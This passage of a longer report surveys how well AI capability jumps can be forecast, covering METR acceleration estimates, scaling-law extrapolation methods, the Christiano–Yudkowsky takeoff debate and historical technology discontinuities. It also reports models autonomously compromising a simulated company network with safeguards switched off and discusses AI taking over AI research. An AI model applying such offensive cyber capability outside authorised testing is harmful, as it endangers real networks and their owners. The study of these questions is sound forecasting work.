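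The best evidence of a recent change comes from Anthropic's own version of the index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR found progress in these scores to be 1.9 times as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's broader estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

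In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR thinks that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration, but it found no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't fully check its reasoning because, according to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

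If the estimate is right, the trend has changed slope, and a forecast based on the earlier slope would fall further behind every month. A change in slope is different from a jump, in which one release scores far above the last. Part of the change may also come from the scale, because equal steps on an index, like equal multiples of the time horizon, need not be equal gains in ability.

### A step on one task

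The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a much sharper change on a single task. It reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both models compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

The conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than intended. The result therefore doesn't show that they could have succeeded from the planned starting point. The comparison between models is fair only if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access.

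Even when one model always fails and the other always succeeds, there is some doubt about the size of the improvement. If each model had made ten attempts, for example, no successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, and ten successes with a rate as low as 74%. But even a rise from 26% to 74% would increase the odds of success eightfold. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer-use tasks, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rise from 65.7% to 72.6% between the same two models, which increases the odds only 1.4-fold.

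The two results can both be right, because an average over many tasks can rise steadily even if each task switches abruptly from failure to success. Michaud and colleagues' theory explains smooth loss curves in a similar way.

An agent's success rate on a single task can rise steeply as the agent improves when the task is a long chain of stages, and retries can make the rise steeper. If a task has 30 stages and allows ten attempts at each, an agent that succeeds in 15% of attempts will get through a given stage 80% of the time, but through all 30 only 0.1% of the time. At 30% per attempt it will complete the task 42% of the time, and at 50%, 97% of the time. A network without active defenders may allow such retries, since nobody reacts to a failed attempt.

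Some benchmarks in the aggregate also leave little room for higher scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations. An index that relies on such scores may not reflect improvements that make a large difference on a harder task.

A forecaster could in principle place a task on the same scale as the index and predict that models will start to succeed when their ability matches its difficulty. But if every model has failed, the results give only a lower limit on that difficulty. Success on easier versions gives some warning. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's smaller, weakly defended network in April 2026, eight months before the report on the hardest one.

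### What changes between releases

Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra can't show which change made the difference. OpenAI describes Astra as the result of work on pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of data), reinforcement learning and alignment. A larger or better pre-trained model might have made each stage more reliable, while reinforcement learning might have taught it to persist after errors. Either could produce a sudden success on a long chain, but they would lead to different forecasts for the next model.

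The software around a model can also change its results. When METR moved to a new testing system, its estimate for GPT-4o fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes on the same tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Most differences between the two systems are within the margin of error, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under the old one. OpenAI updated Codex, its software for running coding agents, alongside Astra, so users who compared the new product with the old one were seeing the effects of both the new model and the new software.

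Spending has grown too. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. An agent with a larger budget can make more attempts and check more of its work, so an old model might pass a task it used to fail only because someone paid for a longer run. METR limits time and tokens and checks whether each model had enough, but a budget that is enough for one model may not let another show its best performance.

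A graph by release date has no points between releases, so it can't separate these changes. If OpenAI had released one Astra model after pre-training and another after reinforcement learning, the network test might have shown two smaller steps, or the same single step at one of the two releases.

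## Extrapolating from smaller models

A developer can avoid much of this confusion by training several small models with the same method, then extrapolating their scores to a larger model that differs only in scale. Extrapolation is hard when the small models nearly always fail the combined task.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) write in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that forecasters can often predict later models' scores accurately if existing models already do better than chance. When every existing model scores at chance level, however, there is no trend to extrapolate, and Snell and colleagues knew of no established way to predict whether or when later models would succeed.

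### Two ways to extrapolate a score

The two-stage method first predicts the large model's loss and then converts that loss into a score. The first stage uses the scaling law L = L₀ + a · C^(−b). The second usually fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of the small models:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k · (L − L\*)))

Here L\* is the loss at which the score reaches 50%, and k sets how steep the curve is. In an invented example, the loss has a floor of 1.7, each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the gap above that floor, L\* is 2.2 and k is 10:

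| Relative compute | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 2.40 | 12% |
| 100 | 2.19 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 2.04 | 83% |

A forecaster who had only the first two models would have to estimate the steepness of the curve from scores of 0.7% and 12%. On a test with 100 questions, the smaller model would probably get none or one right, which is too few to estimate the steepness reliably. Even with the correct curve, small errors in the first stage matter. If the forecaster predicted a loss of 2.24 for the third model, the forecast would be 40% instead of 52%, and a predicted loss of 2.14 would give 65%.

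The direct method leaves out the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, use the formula

−ln Q = A ÷ C^α

where Q is the share of correct answers, and A and α come from fitting the curve to one benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale the scores so that guessing counts as zero. Suppose two models score 10% and 30%, and the second used ten times as much compute. The value of −ln Q has fallen from 2.30 to 1.20, or by 48%. According to the formula, the next tenfold increase will reduce it by another 48%, to 0.63, which corresponds to a score of 53%. A model that scores zero is no help, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

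### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecasts of this kind. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss on the company's own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It also used models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of exercises in writing short Python functions. It registered the HumanEval forecasts before training ended, using only information from before training began.

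OpenAI used the direct formula, with −ln Q averaged over a group of problems. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and published a graph for the third easiest, where the forecast was very accurate. The other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI didn't report the forecast errors as numbers, and it kept GPT-4's size and compute secret, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

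Even a short function needs several steps to be right at once, so this is good evidence that developers can forecast some combined tasks a thousandfold ahead. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and fitted the curve only to problems that every model used had solved at least once in a large number of attempts, so the small models had low but nonzero success rates. The forecast does not cover problems that the small models never solved, which are the ones most likely to look like a breakthrough when a larger model succeeds.

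Averaging logarithms also makes the forecast harder to interpret, because correctly predicting the average logarithm isn't enough to tell a forecaster the average success rate. For example, if a model solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, its average success rate is about 46%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a rate of 9.5%.

OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

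### The wrong answers in multiple-choice tests

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, a study of five model families and twelve benchmarks, that the way multiple-choice tests are scored weakens the relationship between compute and performance. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability of the correct answer among all possible continuations had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when they compared the correct answer only with the other listed options, and it fell further when they marked each answer as right or wrong.

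Performance becomes harder to predict because it depends on how a model divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 40% on a question with four options. If it divides the rest evenly, each wrong option gets 20% and the model answers correctly. If it puts the remaining 60% on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. A forecaster therefore needs to predict the probability of every option. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue that shifts in probability among the wrong options do not cancel out across a large test. Switching to the Brier score did not restore predictability, although Schaeffer's earlier "mirage" paper had used that score to remove jumps.

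This may affect combined questions more, because a wrong option can be the correct answer to part of the question. A model that can recall birth years but cannot combine two facts may choose 1961, the year Barack was born, when asked when his wife was born. As it learns more birth years, it may choose that option more often. Its score could then fall below chance before it starts to rise.

### Bringing the rise forward by fine-tuning

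Snell and colleagues looked for gradual improvement at scales where ordinary tests show none. They used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task. Fine-tuned models started to succeed at a higher loss, and therefore at a smaller scale, than models that saw only a few examples in the prompt. With more fine-tuning examples, success began at an even smaller scale.

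To make a forecast, they take many checkpoints of a small model and fine-tune copies of each on different numbers of examples. They then fit

score = B + A · max(E(D) − L, 0), with E(D) = k · (ln D)^α + c

where L is the loss of the original checkpoint, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and B is the score before the rise. E(D) is the loss at which the rise begins. Extrapolating D down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning.

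They fitted this formula to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and compared the result with models of 7 and 13 billion from the same series, OpenLLaMA. They then removed the best small checkpoints to see how early the forecast would still have worked:

| Benchmark | Task | How far ahead, in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
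| CoLA | Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

A forecast counted as successful if it was within 0.1 of the loss at which the rise began. Many were much closer, but this margin is generous. In a separate example with Meta's LLaMA 2 models, Snell and colleagues estimate that reducing the loss by about 0.15 would require going from 70 billion to 325 billion parameters. At that rate, an error of 0.1 corresponds to nearly tripling the model's size. The larger OpenLLaMA models also existed already, so the researchers did not have to commit to their forecasts before seeing the results.

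GSM8K is the clearest case of a combined task among the four, since each problem takes several steps. Its result is slightly less clear-cut than it looks in the table. One forecast narrowly failed even though it used better checkpoints than the earliest successful forecast. Three of the small checkpoints had technically begun to improve, although they still scored below 3%.

The LLaMA 2 example concerned APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which no model in the series scored above 0.16%. Snell and colleagues predicted that scores would begin to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because doing so would require training a much larger model on the same data.

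They warn that fine-tuning may be less effective for tasks that require a model to combine many skills, such as those of AI agents. They also do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that is already there. The difference matters for compositional generalisation because how quickly a small model learns a combination from examples may be a poor predictor of when a larger one will manage it without them.

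### How often scores follow a regular curve

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. Only 18 (39%) improved along a curve that became a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, varied too much to show a pattern, showed no trend, or rose suddenly.

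Experimental details could also change the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, scores went up and down with scale in one set of experiments but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer options. On BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, one group of models showed no trend because their losses were too similar. A trend appeared in a second group with a wider range of losses.

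The share of tasks that people can forecast could be higher or lower than 39%. It may be higher because Lourie, Hu and Cho counted S-shaped curves as irregular, although the second stage of the two-stage method is designed for them. But they also measured how well a curve fitted existing results, which does not guarantee a good forecast, so the share may be lower.

Krajewski and colleagues trained their own models, with up to 17 billion parameters, on a fixed mixture of data and reached a more favourable conclusion. They fitted curves to the smaller runs and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The direct method had an average error of 2.0% of the actual score, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-stage method. They attribute the two-stage errors to the conversion from loss to score, which magnifies mistakes in the predicted loss.

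On individual benchmarks, the direct method predicts combined tasks less accurately. Its relative errors average 1.9% on six multiple-choice tests but 7.5% on six tests where the model has to produce the answer itself. The second group includes GSM8K, with an error of 9.7%, and a set of programming problems called LBPP, with 13.4%. Because scores on LBPP were low, its error amounts to only about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 5.6 on GSM8K.

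The low errors on multiple-choice tests suggest that shifts among the wrong options don't necessarily ruin a forecast of the total score, at least over a short range and with one training method. But Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five percentage points above guessing, because lower scores were too noisy. When they trained models on ordinary web text alone, the models did no better than guessing on code and mathematics, so there was no curve to fit. They conclude that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute that varies by task. Their test was also less strict than OpenAI's, because they had already trained the larger models when they compared formulas.

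### Signals finer than a score

If small models all fail a hard task, their scores cannot show which is closest to succeeding. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) therefore give each model a worked solution and measure how well the model predicts each next token. One measure is how often the solution's next token is among the model's most likely choices. Another is how uncertain the model is about the next token. They combine ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 possible indicators, or proxy metrics.

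They ranked 18 models with these indicators on six difficult benchmarks, including competition mathematics and programming. They used scores on four benchmarks to choose how to combine the indicators, then tested the ranking on the other two. The average rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 means a perfect ranking, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. In another experiment, they extrapolated scores from early in training across an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of existing methods.

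This approach suits combined tasks because a model that cannot complete a solution may still predict many of its steps. It can also overestimate a model's ability, since the worked solution gives the model some of those steps. A model that reads "Barack's wife is Michelle" only has to supply her birth year, whereas a model working alone has to decide to look up the wife first and get her name right. The solutions in the ranking experiment came from three strong AI models, but people would have to write them for a task that no AI model can do. The ranking results also cover only the order of existing models, so they don't show at what scale a new ability will appear.

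In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict progress curves from the histories of 144 training runs, instead of choosing a formula. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicted scores on 66 tasks over the rest of the run with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. An S-shaped curve had an error of 3.6 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss. The network also estimated its uncertainty fairly well, since ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%.

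A small average error can partly reflect scores that change little. On MMLU, the network's error was 2.0 points, but always predicting the average score from earlier runs gave an error of only 3.9. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the errors were 0.5 and 6.6, a much stronger result. The method also needs the target run to be under way, so it cannot forecast a large model from smaller ones alone. It could help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but if a score is flat for the first 20% of the run, the network has to predict any later rise from how well the model predicts ordinary text.

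Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* what score developers can reach with a given amount of compute. They analysed thousands of models that developers had trained further after the initial training, and estimated the score that 98% of models with similar compute stay below. They then checked whether this limit still held for models released in the following few months.

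The share of later models below the limit was within two percentage points of the intended 98% on four of six benchmarks, including MuSR, which tests multistep reasoning. On the hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics, the limit kept rising, so forecasts based on earlier models were too low. Better training methods can therefore improve performance on a combined task without more initial training compute. Zhang and colleagues checked their limits only within the range of compute that earlier models had covered, so the results do not show how well the limits would extrapolate to larger models. Compute was also only moderately informative. The average error in the share of models below the limit was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a limit that ignored compute.

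### How small the models can be

Extrapolation saves money only if cheap models are informative. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that scaling laws for loss hold even for models with 4 million parameters, but only if researchers choose the hyperparameters very carefully. These are training settings, such as how much each training step changes the model. When the researchers tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

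Small models are more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations of settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tests only a few combinations may therefore underestimate how well the small models can perform, which distorts the curve.

Even careful tuning does not make long-range forecasts reliable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues predicted loss well across about one order of magnitude in model size. When they repeated the fit with different samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther out, mainly because estimates of the floor varied widely. The invented example shows why. Its first three losses are 2.70, 2.40 and 2.19, which imply a floor of 1.70. If the third loss were 2.20, the implied floor would be 1.80, and if it were 2.18, the floor would be about 1.58. The forecasts based on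 2.20 and 2.18 would differ by 0.05 after another tenfold increase in compute and by 0.13 after a 10,000-fold increase. Where the score rises steeply, a 0.13 difference in loss can mean a score of about 21% instead of 50%.

Chance also makes it harder to extrapolate from small models. On a sequence-repetition task in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, all ten runs succeeded at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some runs with smaller models never did.

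Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss do about equally well, and this also held across the two architectures that Lourie, Cho and colleagues compared. A researcher can therefore use small models to find a better design without knowing which abilities it will eventually produce, but only while the training data stay the same. If the data change, small experiments are of limited use for predicting the abilities of large models.

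### Forecasting a combination from its parts

The direct formula suggests another way to forecast a task that small models never complete. Under the independence baseline, −ln Q for the whole is the sum of the values for the parts:

−ln Q = A₁ ÷ C^α₁ + A₂ ÷ C^α₂ + …

Suppose a task has five parts and a small model gets each one right 40% of the time. It completes the whole task about 1% of the time, a rate much harder to measure than the 40%. If every tenfold increase in compute reduces −ln Q by 48%, as in the earlier example, three successive increases raise the success rate on each part to 62%, 78% and 88%, and the forecast for the whole task to 9%, 29% and 52%.

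This forecast fails if the model has the parts but cannot combine them. GPT-3's compositionality gap stayed at about 40% as the models grew, so a forecaster could have measured it on small models and corrected for it. A constant correction would not work where the ability to combine appears separately from the parts, as it did in some of the training experiments.

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints of nine language models on 53 simple tasks and 38 combinations of them, such as turning "run" into "running" and then into "RUNNING". The models learned most combinations after their parts. The order in which tasks appeared was also similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. A developer could therefore use the order seen in one model to judge which abilities are likely to come next in another.

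They also predicted the learning curve of each combination without using its scores, by combining the curves of tasks with similar internal representations. The predictions explained between 68% and 84% of the variation in scores during training, depending on the model. This measure ignores constant errors, so a prediction that was always ten percentage points too high could still get 100%.

These predictions do not forecast when a model will first succeed at a task. For each point in training, Liu, Sun and colleagues used scores on other tasks from that same point, not from earlier ones. They took internal representations only from prompts the model had answered correctly, so the model had to be able to do the task already. They also left out tasks whose scores barely changed. Most of these involved spelling a word backwards, and the models usually scored zero on them throughout training.

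Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, made forecasts for individual runs of small models before the results existed. Howe watched for a precursor, a part of the mechanism that forms before the ability itself. The first rule, which required only the precursor, failed in an artificial language where paying attention to the previous token was useful for another reason. The precursor formed even when Howe had blocked the ability from developing, so the rule gave a false alarm in all ten of those runs. A stricter rule, which also required other parts of the mechanism, gave no false alarms and correctly predicted the order in which the runs would gain the ability. Like Nanda and colleagues' measurements, the rule depended on already knowing the mechanism.

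## The record of human forecasters and the history of technology

When nobody knows the mechanism behind an ability and small models lack it entirely, forecasters have to rely on judgement and the history of other technologies. Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, have argued for years about what that history implies. They disagree mainly about how suddenly AI will transform the world. That question is far broader than when models will learn to combine skills, but much of their reasoning applies to both.

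### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of an invention is easier to build than the invention itself, so somebody will usually build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would still be extremely useful, and people would already be using it when the powerful one arrived. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports Christiano's forecast that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output now grows roughly 3% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling it in four years would require growth of about 19% a year. Christiano puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

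Yudkowsky accepts that some underlying quantity may grow smoothly, but thinks people may identify it only in hindsight. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. When its IQ goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports progress on some benchmark. When it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely, although the growth rate is the same.

Yudkowsky also thinks that some inventions have no useful precursors. One of his examples is a nuclear pile, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, then after 10,000 generations the number of neutrons falls to about 1/22,000 of what it was. If each is 1.001 times the size, the number grows about 22,000-fold. A pile just below the threshold is nearly identical to one just above it, but is useless as a source of power.

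His main biological example is the human brain. The step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the step to humans led to mathematics and spacecraft. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for science or technology, so it could leave simple, valuable changes unused for a long time. He expects AI developers, who are looking for usefulness, to find such changes early. He adds that features nobody is trying to improve often change rapidly.

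This exception matters for compositional generalisation. Developers work on coding, mathematics and popular benchmarks, but nobody works on most of the billions of possible combinations of skills. Even by Christiano's reasoning, a model could abruptly gain the ability to combine skills in one of these ways.

Both views also fit a model that improves steadily at each part of a task while its exact-match score stays near zero and then climbs steeply. Before the climb, Christiano's argument implies that models should complete shorter or easier versions of the task, and that someone should find those versions useful. On Yudkowsky's view, these earlier models may be able to do most parts of the task and still achieve almost nothing that people care about.

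Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a bet that would separate their views. They settled on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, by 2025 (Christiano, 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*). Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. If it happened, an observer who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, because he had given it twice the probability. If it didn't, the observer should favor Christiano by a factor of only 92/84, or about 1.1.

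Yudkowsky won the bet in 2025, when models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems. But his win is weak evidence for or against jumps. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. Christiano had also warned that the bet would not test whether trends continue, because automated theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate and had attracted little investment.

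### A search for jumps in older technologies

Yudkowsky and Christiano both appeal to history, but Yudkowsky cites nuclear weapons, Bitcoin and the Wright brothers, while Christiano cites chess programs, computers and ships. AI Impacts tried to go beyond selected examples by counting how often technologies had advanced abruptly.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to the speed of transatlantic messages. The researchers collected possible jumps from their own knowledge, online searches and outside suggestions. For each one, they chose a measure and calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate the advance was worth.

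| Size of discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| At least 10 years, and robust | 20 | 16 |
| At least 100 years, and robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 discontinuities in the last row:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship Great Eastern
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
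- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the intercontinental ballistic missile
- a ceramic superconductor

Like the missile, the flight followed steady progress that had been out of sight. As Grace explains, the Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could fly about as fast as the record-holding ocean liner of 1909, but only for a few hundred feet. Aircraft then improved in speed and range, but this didn't affect the transatlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. In 1919 an aircraft crossed at around four times the speed of the fastest liner, an advance equal to 351 years of earlier progress. An exact-match score can hide a model's gradual progress in the same way.

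Nuclear weapons arrived with much less warning. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of the same weight of TNT to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. They relied on a physical process that scientists had only recently discovered, so a forecaster who studied the trend in chemical explosives would have found no sign of them.

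The size of a jump also depends on what researchers measure and which curve they extend. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for this. Christiano gives ships as one example of smooth progress, yet the Great Eastern was either one of the ten largest jumps or a fairly modest one, depending on the curve.

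### Applying the historical rate to AI

Twelve of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, or 32%, had at least one robust jump of a century or more of progress. AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound, because it looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts from a separate list of 50 technologies, of which 12 seemed to have had a big discontinuity. It assumes that closer study would confirm a third of these, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%, and suggests that even this may be too high.

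Such figures are hard to turn into a forecast for AI. In AI Impacts' data, the average trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump, while each new data point had a 1.4% chance. If an AI benchmark gets 20 new record scores in a year, the chance of a large jump that year is 0.1% by the yearly rate but about 25% by the rate per data point. The century threshold is also a poor fit for AI trends that are a few years old and double within months.

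Grace also found that trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 discontinuities of at least ten years, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. This fits Christiano's remark about features that nobody is trying to improve, although the average includes many jumps from unclear trends. The survey's two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, had no discontinuities that large, but the image recognition data covered only two years of earlier progress.

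AI might also be an exception to any historical rate of jumps. One argument is that AI will speed up its own development, but AI Impacts replies that such feedback loops are common and rarely come to dominate. Another is that intelligence depends on one simple discovery, but AI Impacts replies that people have made many simple discoveries and jumps have still been rare. It found none of the arguments for an exception convincing but left the question open. It wrote this before finishing its survey, when it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years, and Grace later concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought. METR's view that AI research assistance probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic is evidence that the feedback has begun, though so far it has sped up progress without producing a jump.

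AI Impacts also suggests a way to deal with abilities that start from zero, which its formula can't measure. An important new ability should raise some broader quantity that people were already measuring. For example, a model's first success at combining two skills has no earlier trend, but the share of a company's programming work that the model can complete has one. If that share stays on its old curve, the new combination has not yet made much practical difference.

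Jumps often came with lasting changes in speed. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a relatively sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of these, at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, went from rising 0.41 degrees a year to rising 5.7. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect progress to stay faster afterwards.

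### Too low a slope, or a missed break

Progress can beat a forecast because the forecaster underestimated the slope of a smooth curve or because the curve broke. Both can produce the same result at the end of the forecast period, but intermediate results differ if the score is on a scale where steady progress forms a straight line. If someone expects one unit of progress a year and the true rate is two, the forecast is already half a unit too low after six months. If the curve instead breaks in the tenth month, the forecast is accurate for nine months and then fails. Forecasters can therefore use intermediate results to correct a slope in time, but not to foresee a break.

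In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These are some of the forecasts for the end of 2026:

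| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The programming forecast was already too low a year before its deadline, so a break during 2026 can't explain the error. Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old and new ones. He also did not fully appreciate that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Both reasons would lead him to forecast too low a slope, but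 the first also shows how a break can cause slope errors later, when forecasters hesitate to believe in the new trend.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath consists of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the best score was 2% when survey participants made their forecasts, or 24% counting OpenAI's o3, which arrived soon afterwards. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. In August 2025, Todd forecast 32% by the end of 2026, which was lower than the survey's median for the end of 2025.

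Log-odds are a suitable scale for checking whether the curve then departed from its trend, since a percentage has to flatten as it nears 100. On that scale, a straight line from 2% at the start of 2025 to 40.7% at the end reaches about 91% nine months later, close to the actual 94%. That would suggest the curve was steep but smooth, and that Todd got the slope wrong. But a line that starts from o3's 24% reaches only about 55%, which would make the rise in 2026 look like a departure from the trend. We would need more scores from the months in between to decide which reading is right, preferably ones that don't depend on a single model released just after the survey.

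Forecasters could also overestimate the speed of progress. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved "no", but a model passed that level within the next nine months.

Forecasters did not consistently underestimate AI in the other results of Epoch's survey. The median forecast was almost exactly right for open-ended machine-learning problems (1.1 against a result of 1.13) and too high for fixing software bugs (88% against 80.9%). It was too low for cybersecurity competitions (62% against 82%) and simple computer tasks (60% against 72.6%). Most of the large errors in Todd's article are in forecasts for 2026, by which time an underestimated rate of progress had produced a larger error.

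### Cotra's forecast of the time horizon

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the time horizon the best AI agents would reach by the end of the year. The best measured model then had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra explains that the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, and that she raised her median to 24 hours because progress might have sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours.

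By 5 March she thought this was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours and had at least once solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, but only four of them reliably. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

METR's November estimate for recent models, about a working week, falls between her two forecasts. Starting from five hours, her January forecast of 24 hours required about 2.3 doublings, METR's estimate of 40 hours required three, and her March forecast of 100 hours required 4.3. Her January forecast therefore assumed growth that was too slow, but it was not a serious miss because the result was near her 80th percentile. Her March forecast looks too high, perhaps because she put too much weight on one fast, uncertain step. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks, but these figures can be explained without a break in the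 trend.

Cotra also described how a break might happen. A team can easily divide a month-long project, but a one-hour debugging task is almost impossible to split. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might be able to manage others and make progress on projects of any length. The time horizon would then rise sharply without a matching improvement in any single agent. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months.

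Forecasters disagree about whether the horizon should already be bending upwards. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this disagreement can produce vastly different predictions, which is one reason they now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Cotra's January forecasts also included a 10% chance that AI would take over all AI research by the end of the year. In March she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that 10% again seemed about right, and that she saw no solid trend showing it would not happen soon.

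### A first success in mathematics

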